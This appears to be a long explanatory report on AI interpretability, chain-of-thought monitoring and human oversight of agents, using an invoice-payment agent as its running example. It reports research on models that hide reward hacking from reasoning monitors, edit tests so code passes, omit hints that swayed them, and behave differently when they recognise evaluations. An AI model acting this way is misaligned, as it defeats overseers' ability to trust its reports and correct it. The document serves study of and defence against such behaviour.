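A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations. A *neuron* is a unit that computes one of these numbers, and a *direction* is a weighted combination of many of them. Researchers look for neurons or directions that stand for something a person would recognize.

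Suppose engineers want to know whether the invoice agent's model keeps track of missing goods. They collect invoices with and without deliveries, and look for a pattern of activity inside the model that is strong for one group and weak for the other. This shows only a correlation, so they then change the pattern directly. They add it while the model processes an invoice whose goods arrived, and see whether the agent now holds the payment. Then they remove it while the model processes an invoice whose goods are missing, and see whether the agent pays. If both changes reverse the decision, the model probably uses the pattern. If removing it makes no difference, the model may not use the pattern or may hold the same information somewhere else. The engineers should also try random changes of the same size, because a large enough change will disrupt almost any calculation.

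In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei describes his company Anthropic's progress in explaining networks from the inside. Its researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that represents the first network's activations as a small number of "features" from a very long list. They found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts. When they amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. They also traced how features trigger one another. For example, when the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Texas" feature activates, followed by "Austin".

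The bridge experiment shows that the feature can change what the model writes, but not that it caused any particular sentence in normal use. To test that, researchers would have to switch the feature off and see whether the sentence changes.

Interpretability methods can also find concepts that aren't there. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found parts of the brain that predicted the emotional situations. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that heat maps, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Developers can guard against this by running the same method on an untrained copy of the model. If "missing goods" turns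 up there too, the pattern may come from the invoices or the method, and is poor evidence of anything the model learned.

A newer method translates activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training favors informative descriptions because the rebuilding fails when a description leaves out too much. But it does not directly reward them for being true, and a fluent sentence is easier to believe than a list of numbers, so the researchers checked their case studies with independent methods.

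### Can people understand single neurons?

For years, most interpretability researchers thought that single neurons were the wrong thing to study. Anthropic (2023) gave the usual reason, that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. One neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent several unrelated concepts. If so, engineers have to separate the concepts with a tool such as a sparse autoencoder before they can interpret the network, and any errors the autoencoder makes end up in the explanation.

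In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped discover the example that introduced superposition. Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata now estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Some neurons that appear to mix unrelated functions make sense once one watches them develop. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", later also to "diy", and finally to the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

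The essay is presented as a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure comes from preliminary audits. Cammarata warns that the figure depends on which weak activations are included and what counts as a single job. This is a problem because someone who expects to find one job can often think of a description broad enough to cover two.

Testing what a description can predict is therefore more informative. In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in a related Qwen model. Using only a neuron's description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it, although the comparison was with random text, which is easier to rule out than a passage on a similar subject. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced it with a simulation based on its description. For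 strong activations, the simulation repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could have repaired.

In November, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) came to a similar view by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* describes a neuron that adds the word "John" for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't quite confirm Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron could add one concept in one sentence and an unrelated one in the next without ever adding both together.

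Explaining a decision also takes far more than understanding a single neuron. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that an investigator could ignore most neurons at any given moment. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) then measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the increase in error within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token (a word or part of one) rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one second per neuron, a person would need more than three days to examine the neurons behind a single token in the largest model.

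Software can do much of that reading. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that tracing the causes of an output required no more neurons than sparse autoencoder features. They then built a method that traces which neurons caused a given output. Someone still has to turn the result into an answer that an investigator can use.

Neuron descriptions can also miss rare cases, because they come from the texts on which researchers observed the neuron. Tigges and colleagues themselves report a "Colorado" neuron with a rare second role involving tornadoes. Such an omission hardly matters for explaining why the invoice agent misread an ordinary total, but it matters a great deal for ruling out an aim that appears only in unusual circumstances. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that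 researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behavior in situations nobody had tried.

### Networks designed to be readable

Developers could also train a network to be easier to interpret, but they have to choose this design before training. In November 2025, OpenAI tried this with small language models, forcing almost all the connections between neurons to zero during training. In an ordinary model, each neuron connects to thousands of others, so it is hard to isolate the path that leads to a particular output. With few connections, researchers could remove everything that was unnecessary for a task and trace the connections that remained.

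One task was to close a string of text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit detects the opening mark, records whether it is single or double, and copies this information to the end of the string, where the model has to produce the matching mark. This explanation is among the best available for a trained network because the researchers could check that these few parts were enough to do the task and that the model failed without them.

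The task is also very simple. The sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, so a training run that would normally cost $1 million might cost between $100 million and $1 billion. No company would build its best agent this way. Larger sparse models offered a better combination of ability and readability, but OpenAI had trouble making them much larger while keeping them readable. The approach makes more sense for a small component with one critical job, such as deciding whether a bank account matches, although ordinary code could do that job without the added expense.

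Less demanding changes have had more modest effects. SoLU, a replacement for the function that determines how strongly each neuron fires, raised the share of neurons for which a person could quickly form a clear hypothesis from 35% to 60%, with no loss of performance. But it may have made some other features harder to find, which would leave someone looking for hidden aims worse off.

Cammarata's results with image networks are more encouraging. In the original version of a network called InceptionV1, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. In a version with the same size and training data, but with architectural improvements that engineers had developed for other reasons, 99–100% were. If language models behave the same way, making them readable may require giving up much less than OpenAI's experiment suggests. But readable neurons are a weaker achievement than a complete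 circuit, and classifying images is a much narrower task than running an agent.

### An audit before release

In November 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos 5.2. For part of its audit, Anthropic automatically generated transcripts of the model in various situations, and an investigator reviewed each one, using interpretability tools to look inside the model. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 on several internal states, including whether the model treated the situation as a test. A score of 1 meant the state was absent. Scores from 2 to 5 meant the evidence was weak or the state had no connection to anything the model did, and scores of 6 or more meant the internal readings connected the state to a concrete choice.

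Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher for awareness of being tested in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that the most important question, how this awareness changed the model's behavior, is still open. The system card offers little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. If the model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is. It could also behave worse, for example because it treats a staged emergency as fiction, and then the audit would be too pessimistic.

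cheema also found it unclear how common the awareness was. The 43% leaves out transcripts in which the model recognized a test but the judge saw no effect on its choices. It also applies to the situations in this audit and can't tell anyone how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use.

Still, an audit that relied only on transcripts could have missed some of this, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always include what auditors need. In an earlier audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their translations of activations to find cases in which the model took the situation for a test but didn't mention it.

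Auditors could also suppress the internal pattern for "this is a test", run the same situations again and count how often the model misbehaves. A large increase would show that the original results were too favorable. No increase would be reassuring only if the auditors had found the right pattern and no other part of the model carried the same information. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that awareness of testing may be more common than the company believes, and this caution seems justified.

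### Amodei and Nanda on what would count as success

Amodei's essay argues for such audits as a condition of trusting powerful models. He compares looking for deception in a model's behavior to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may tell an investigator something but is unreliable. He wants a "brain scan" that is very likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power, before a company deploys a model.

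He bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal that by 2027 interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems". But he opposed mandating such scans at that stage because it wasn't clear what a law should require. He preferred to make companies disclose how they use interpretability to test models.

The scan also has to remain independent of training. If developers train a model until its internal readings look good, they may get a model whose harmful aims no longer show up in the readings. Amodei recommends treating the scan like a hidden exam. Developers should be very hesitant to train on its results, and should not use it too many times to adjust the same model, because each use leaks a little information about the exam. The same problem arises if a developer can submit twenty versions of the invoice agent and keep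 the one that passes.

In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, rejects his earlier view that looking inside a model is the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He accepts that behavior is poor evidence of honesty when a model is good at deceiving, but thinks people hold interpretability to a lower standard. Interpretability tools miss some concepts and misdescribe others. Researchers have no known correct explanation to check theirs against, and a capable model might learn to arrange its computations so that the tools fail.

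Nanda's most important objection is that finding a deceptive mechanism is much easier than proving that there is none. An auditor who finds nothing may have overlooked it, and nobody knows whether 90% or 99.99% of the model would have to be understood to rule out deception. One commenter proposed running only the part of the model that people understand. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, this would remove any deception hidden in the other 0.1%. Another replied that existing explanations accounted for perhaps 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they described, and a model reduced to that extent would be useless.

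Amodei and Nanda disagree mainly over how much a scan that finds no problems could prove. Amodei wants to use interpretability alongside other techniques, and Nanda acknowledges that Amodei never quite claims it is the only reliable method. Amodei would consider it a success if a scan caught most serious problems and developers could use it as an independent check on their training. Nanda suggests that "high reliability" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and doesn't expect any current approach to achieve that for AI far more capable than people. He would be satisfied with a tool that catches some of what other safeguards miss. In his summary of an interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin suggests that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should be useful if other methods help fill the gaps.

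Nanda cares so much about whether safeguards fail in different ways because a second safeguard adds little if it misses the same models as the first. Suppose behavioral tests miss 20% of dangerous models and an internal audit misses 30%. If the misses are independent, only 6% of dangerous models get past both. If every model that gets past the behavioral tests also gets past the audit, 20% get through, and the audit adds nothing. Five independent safeguards that each missed 20% would let through about 0.03%, which is well within Nanda's standard, but a model that can get past four of them would very likely have a better than average chance of getting past the fifth.

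Nanda seems right about what a clean audit can establish today. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully but now gives more attention to work that could improve safety within 18 months, such as detecting unspoken misbehavior and finding the causes of incidents. This shift doesn't refute Amodei's forecast, which has years left to run, but it means that a developer can more easily promise to investigate a particular incident with internal tools than to certify that a model has no harmful aims.

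Some of these narrower uses already work reasonably well. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviors that researchers had trained into models. They also studied methods meant to make a model forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who claims to have removed such knowledge should therefore have to provide more evidence than a low test score.

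Both sides could also measure results from the auditing game that Olah proposed. Anthropic has run a version of it with several investigating teams, and Amodei reports that more than one of them found the planted fault, some with the help of interpretability tools. A developer could repeat this with many different faults and publish how many the auditors found and missed, and how often they reported a fault in an unaltered model. If the auditors found all of 59 randomly chosen faults, that would support a detection rate above 95% for planted faults of that kind, by the same arithmetic as the invoice test.

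## Whether a language model's written reasoning can serve as its explanation

A language-model agent usually writes out its reasoning before it acts. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and it looks like an explanation. For the Alder Furniture invoice, the agent might go through the order, the delivery and the bank account and then write, "Everything matches, so I'll schedule the payment." Anyone can read this without studying the model's neurons, and a clerk or a second program could still stop the payment before the money leaves.

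In July 2025, researchers from rival AI companies and outside institutes jointly published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). They called reasoning in human language a "unique opportunity" for AI safety because people can search it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but they expected some misbehavior to go unnoticed. They also thought the opportunity might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

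Whether the text can serve as an explanation depends on whether it had anything to do with the action.

### Working memory or a story told afterward

A standard language model writes one token at a time and runs a fixed number of layers to produce each one. If a calculation has more consecutive steps than the model has layers, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. When the invoice agent adds up a long list of items this way, the running totals are part of the calculation, and changing one in the text should change the final sum.

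If the clerk asks the next day why the agent paid, the model reads the log and writes a new answer. That answer is a post hoc explanation, so it can't have caused the payment.

Reasoning that a model writes before it acts can also misrepresent how it made its decision. A model may settle on an answer as soon as it reads the question and then write an argument for it. Researchers can test for this by cutting the reasoning short, inserting a mistake or paraphrasing it, and seeing whether the answer changes. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes an experiment by Lanham and colleagues in which models could still reach the correct answer after such changes. *Lie to Me* (2026), a later study of reasoning models, cites evidence that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a single score can't describe how faithful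 a model's reasoning is in general.

METR (2025), a group that tests AI systems, describes a Google DeepMind study that found a model's written reasoning to be more faithful when the model couldn't complete the task without it. That finding alone doesn't justify relying on the reasoning for hard tasks and ignoring it for easy ones.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) replaces the division between necessary and unnecessary reasoning with several levels. It also separates *process* questions, about what steps the model took or what topics it considered, from *influence* questions, about why it gave a particular answer. The invoice agent may have to write out its addition, but it doesn't have to mention that a note describing Alder Furniture as "a trusted partner" made it less careful about a smudged total. The written reasoning could then correctly answer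 a process question about the sum but be useless for the influence question, which is usually the one an investigator has.

### The hint experiment

To find out whether a model's reasoning reveals what influenced it, researchers can plant an influence themselves:

1. They give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask the same question again with a cue pointing to another answer, such as "A professor thinks it's C."
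3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to C.
4. They check whether the reasoning in those cases mentions the cue.

The score is the fraction of switches in which the text acknowledges the cue. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses another language model to check for this acknowledgment instead of searching for keywords, because a text can repeat words from the cue even when the cue did not affect the reasoning.

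Suppose testers take 200 invoices that the agent put on hold and add the line "The regional manager is keen to see this one paid." The agent now pays 60 of them and mentions the manager in its reasoning for 15 of those 60, a score of 25%. As in the earlier payment test, some of these changes may be random. If the agent also pays 10 of the 200 when the added line is about the weather, the manager probably accounts for only about 50 of the 60 changes. The corrected score would be 15 out of 50, or 30%. Without a control like this, random changes make the reasoning look less faithful than it is.

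Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known early test of whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in 2023. In one experiment, they showed models example questions whose correct answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often for new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. Across the experiments, cues like this one lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

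Those models had not learned to reason at length. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested two of them with six kinds of hints. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. For hints suggesting that the model had obtained the answer through unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't seem to explain the omissions.

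The same researchers also trained models on tasks with a planted shortcut that earned the reward for a wrong answer. The models learned to take the shortcut more than 99% of the time, but in most of these tasks they mentioned it in their written reasoning less than 2% of the time.

Results from other tests are more mixed. *Lie to Me* describes one that found three reasoning models, including R1, substantially more faithful than models without this training. That test used only one set of exam questions and one type of hint, which exploits a model's tendency to agree with the user. Another study found frequent unfaithful reasoning in ordinary use, without planted hints. The percentages are therefore poor estimates for today's models, which are far more capable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the results do show that a reasoning model's text can omit something that influenced it.

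### Leaving out the hint without inventing a reason

A model may leave out a hint and still give reasons that affected its action. After reading the line about the manager, the invoice agent might write, "The smudged digit is probably an 8, so the total is within the limit," and pay. If testers change "probably an 8" to "probably a 9" and the agent holds the payment, the sentence was part of the cause, and the hint influenced the action by influencing what the agent wrote.

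*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* raises the possibility that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Its experiments used small models, with at most eight billion parameters, but the point applies more widely. A low hint score may mean that the written reasoning is incomplete rather than false.

The missing part may matter more to the company than the rest, though. An auditor who reads the sentence about the digit will think the agent made a visual judgment, and won't learn that a manager's wishes can get an invoice paid. If outside pressure must be disclosed, an explanation that omits it does not meet the requirement, even if what it does include is faithful.

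*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* cites another objection, from Parcalabescu and Frank, that existing tests of faithfulness can be seen as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how the model works internally. That is a fair description of the hint experiment, which needs no access to the model's internals. Developers who have that access can also inspect the model's activations, though that method has its own limits. A company that only rents the model usually can't, so the hint experiment is more practical for most buyers, although it can only detect influences that somebody thought to plant.

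### How a penalty can hide a shortcut

If developers penalize a model during training for writing "I'll edit the test so that my code passes," the model may stop writing the sentence but still edit the test.

Suppose a coding model earns 10 points whenever its program passes the tests. An honest attempt works 40% of the time, while editing the tests always works. The developer now subtracts 8 points whenever the reasoning mentions editing them:

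| What the model does | Average points before the penalty | Average points after |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 4 | 4 |
| Edits the tests and mentions it | 10 | 2 |
| Edits the tests without mentioning it | 10 | 10 |

With the penalty, honest work scores higher than open cheating, as the developer wanted, but silent cheating still scores highest. If some cheating runs happen to leave out the incriminating sentence, they score best, and training makes similar runs more likely, even if the model never plans to deceive.

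In the 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers looked for *reward hacking* in coding agents such as o3-mini. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing what the task's designers intended. Having GPT-4o, a weaker model, read the agents' reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only their actions and outputs. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward. A little of this training produced more capable and better-behaved agents. With too much of it, the agents still cheated at a significant rate but wrote reasoning that hid their intent.

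Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a similar case from a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61% during training, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Somebody who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

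If the signs in the solutions are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 at the end. The number of unmentioned ones would have risen from about 11 to about 46, a fourfold increase, which is larger than the change between the last two percentages.

In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, although it comes from one small run and one comparison. The penalized model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so its reasoning had become less informative but not useless. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

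Companies can also break such a rule by accident in models they release. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in around 8% of training episodes. This was at least the company's second independent incident of this kind. The 8% measures exposure, not how much the model's reasoning changed. Still, two incidents are enough to doubt that a written policy will prevent a third, and Redwood Research has a good case for demanding better procedures.

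Training may make a model's reasoning less revealing even if the grader never sees that reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments that penalized small simulated agents only for what they wrote in their final output. When the penalty was for mentioning a form of cheating, the agents stopped mentioning it in their reasoning too. The same network writes both texts, so a habit learned in one can spread to the other. These are early results from toy tasks, but they suggest that developers should measure how the reasoning changes after any training that discourages an admission.

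*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that a misspecified reward can itself make reasoning harder to monitor, and it begins to develop a remedy. A reward is misspecified when it reinforces something other than what the developer wants, as in the coding example. So a developer who never penalizes the reasoning still has to specify the rest of the reward correctly.

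### Models that need to write less

Some threats to written reasoning come from making models better. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues at OpenAI examined several stages of a model's development. They measured how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, and its *controllability*, which is how well it can control what its reasoning looks like, for example by avoiding a certain word when told to.

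The more a model can work out without writing, the less it needs to write down. A model that can shape its written reasoning on request might also be able to keep something out of it.

Wang and colleagues found that silent reasoning improves as *perplexity* falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Developers try to lower perplexity in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, so they can't easily avoid improving silent reasoning too. Some changes to a model's architecture also improved silent reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase controllability.

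The researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. They acknowledge that both measures are imperfect. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and a model that can control its reasoning may never use that ability to hide anything.

The evidence on controllability has also changed within a year. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that several leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning, and called this good news. Controllability rose somewhat with model size but fell quickly with more post-training (the training that follows pretraining) and longer thinking. The November study found that reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, can increase controllability. The two results may be compatible, since much depends on what a model is trained to do. But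 a developer can't assume that more training will keep the reasoning hard to control.

Architecture can more directly affect how much of its reasoning a model writes down. A *looped transformer* runs the same layers several times before it writes each token. With 60 layers and four passes, a calculation can go through 240 layers per token instead of 60, so steps that the model would once have had to write out can stay inside the network. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) discusses rumors that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra works this way and hides its reasoning, and treats the link between looping and hidden reasoning as an open question. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers have said Astra appears to do less of its reasoning in visible text.

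The length of a model's written reasoning is a poor guide to whether it can serve as an explanation. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two looped models on eight tasks with different numbers of passes. On most tasks, the models wrote about the same amount however many passes they made. Changes in length had no significant correlation with changes in how well a monitor performed (0.25 and 0.17 on a scale from −1 to 1). With 32 comparisons, the test could have missed a moderate relationship, but a minimum length, such as 500 words, is clearly the wrong thing for a developer to promise.

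In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, found that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

### Training for more informative reasoning

Training may also be able to reverse some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They use *mutual information*, which measures how much a reader's uncertainty about the output falls after reading the reasoning:

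I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

Here C is the reasoning, Y is the output, and H is uncertainty in bits. Suppose a reader thinks the invoice agent is equally likely to pay or hold, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the reasoning always leaves the reader 90% sure of one or the other, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning has provided about 0.53 bits.

The method needs no monitor and no list of forbidden content, so it does not reward the model for fooling a particular monitor. Bakker and Anwar's team tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them because it had been trained against a monitor. Monitoring improved for all three. The method also helped monitors predict when models whose reasoning had not become harder to monitor would give unsafe responses.

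This is encouraging, but reasoning can be informative about an action without giving the reason for it. A reader would learn almost everything about the output from "I'm going to pay this invoice" without learning anything about the manager. The team did find that the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer, which a bare announcement would not achieve. Running a hint experiment before and after the extra training would be a good way to test whether the training also makes models mention what influenced them.

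### Why incomplete reasoning is still worth reading

Monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. This finding is compatible with the hint experiments, because written reasoning that leaves out most bad reasons can still reveal many that would otherwise go unnoticed.

Suppose an improper influence determines 1% of the invoice agent's payments. Suppose also that the written reasoning mentions the influence in 25% of those cases, the rate Anthropic measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and wrongly suggests one in 1% of the other cases. A mention then raises the probability of improper influence from 1% to about 20%, which is high enough that a clerk should check the payment. The absence of a mention lowers the probability only to about 0.8%, so it should give the clerk almost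 no reassurance.

Developers looking for a recurring fault are in a better position. If the same influence affects ten payments and the reasoning has a 25% chance of mentioning it each time, the chance of at least one mention is

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94

One mention of the influence may be enough to find the fault and correct it everywhere. But the calculation assumes that the omissions are independent. If training has led the model never to mention this influence, its written reasoning won't reveal the fault, however many payments are reviewed.

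Written reasoning is therefore better suited to development explainability than to operational explainability. An engineer can use it to form a hypothesis, then test it by changing the input. It would be a mistake to send the same text to a supplier as the reason for withholding payment, or to treat it in court as proof that the agent did or did not act wrongly. Where the company has ordinary code that performs the checks, the clerk's message should still come from those checks.

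### What developers can promise about reasoning text

Developers cannot currently ensure that a model's written reasoning is always faithful, and it is probably impossible to verify, but they can meet more limited requirements on how they treat the text.

The most important requirement is **not to penalize a model for what its reasoning reveals**. Developers have done this by accident, so they should also have to check which graders could see the reasoning and report the share of training episodes in which any of them did. The requirement should not ban all training that affects reasoning, because that would rule out the kind Bakker and Anwar propose. Such a ban could hardly be enforced anyway, since training on final answers changes the reasoning too.

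Retaining the written reasoning is difficult because the company that runs the agent may never receive it. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared what vendors offered in May 2026. OpenAI gave customers summaries of the reasoning rather than the original text. Anthropic could return the full text, a model-written summary, or nothing, and it returned nothing by default for some models. Summarizing adds another step at which the real reason for an action can be lost. A company buying an agent should therefore ask for the original text to be included in the agent's record. If the vendor refuses, the company should ask the vendor to store the text and release it to investigators after an incident.

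Developers should also **measure the reasoning regularly**, using the same tests for each new model. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes three types of test. The first changes something about the input, as in a hint experiment. The second checks whether a monitor can tell how the model reached its answer, and the third checks whether it can identify a property of the result, such as a hidden shortcut. The score is the share of relevant cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

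OpenAI released most of the datasets and the code for the score in April 2026, along with a filter for cases in which random variation hides the effect of the change, so other developers have little excuse not to run similar tests. If they delay, a model can be released before anyone knows what it can do. Cheng points out that this happened with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was unusually good at controlling its reasoning, because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

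When a score falls, developers need to know why. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) divides monitoring into a chain of five conditions, the last of which is that the monitor catches the harm, and proposes an indicator for each. If several indicators get worse together, monitoring first failed at the earliest broken condition. Developers should replace the monitor if it is weak, but a better one won't help if the model doesn't write down the relevant reasoning.

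The last requirement is **disclosure when a new architecture or training method removes reasoning from the text**. The 2025 joint paper asked developers to evaluate and report on monitorability. Constantin notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote it and has since warned against a race into unmonitorability. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) asks more specifically that all leading developers publish, as OpenAI has, how their models' perplexity relates to the length of the tasks those models can complete without writing any reasoning.

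Such figures would help a company decide whether to switch its invoice agent to a newer model. If the new model can read an invoice, weigh the evidence and choose an action without writing anything down, the company may need to move more of the decision into ordinary code or have a person review more payments. The company needs to know this before switching, because it can't recover reasoning the model never wrote down.

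## Whether explanations help the people who oversee agents

Even if the invoice agent's messages are all faithful and have passed their acceptance test, the accounts clerk may approve payments they should have stopped. Only experiments with people can show whether explanations improve the clerk's decisions.

### What would count as help

A helpful explanation might lead the clerk to accept more of the agent's correct actions or reject more of its wrong ones. Researchers have to count these separately, because a clerk who approves every payment will accept all the correct ones, and a clerk who holds every payment will stop all the wrong ones. Accepting wrong advice is called *over-reliance*.

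An explanation might also help people predict what the agent will do. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a simple test in which people see a situation and an explanation, then pick the agent's next action from a list. Because an agent may take thousands of actions, researchers can also ask people what the agent is trying to achieve over its next few actions. Finally, an explanation might help people find a fault sooner. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants look for the event that makes a simulated car switch from normal driving to trying to hit other cars.

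Asking people whether they trust an agent or like its explanations is a poor way to judge how well they perform, though it is easier than testing them. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), 100 people used explanations to work out which goal a Pac-Man agent was pursuing. Their accuracy did not correlate with how easy they found the task, and it correlated only very weakly with their confidence. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust in a model depended mostly on whether they agreed with its verdict, even when its reasoning was flawed. Those who agreed also noticed fewer of the flaws.

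A list of the clerk's approvals isn't enough either. As *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out, a record of accept and reject decisions looks the same whether the reviewer checked carefully or approved everything by habit. To find out whether the clerk is checking carefully, the company could mix a few invoices with known faults into the work and count how many the clerk stops.

### Checking an agent that uses a web browser

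Some of the most direct evidence comes from Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They ran three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that does tasks in a web browser and displays its steps, reasons and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In one task, participants had the agent work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a food order and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

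The next study tested shorter summaries of what the agent had done. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 65% of the time with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though they took longer with the checklist. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. Each summary came with different tasks, which may account for some of the difference in accuracy.

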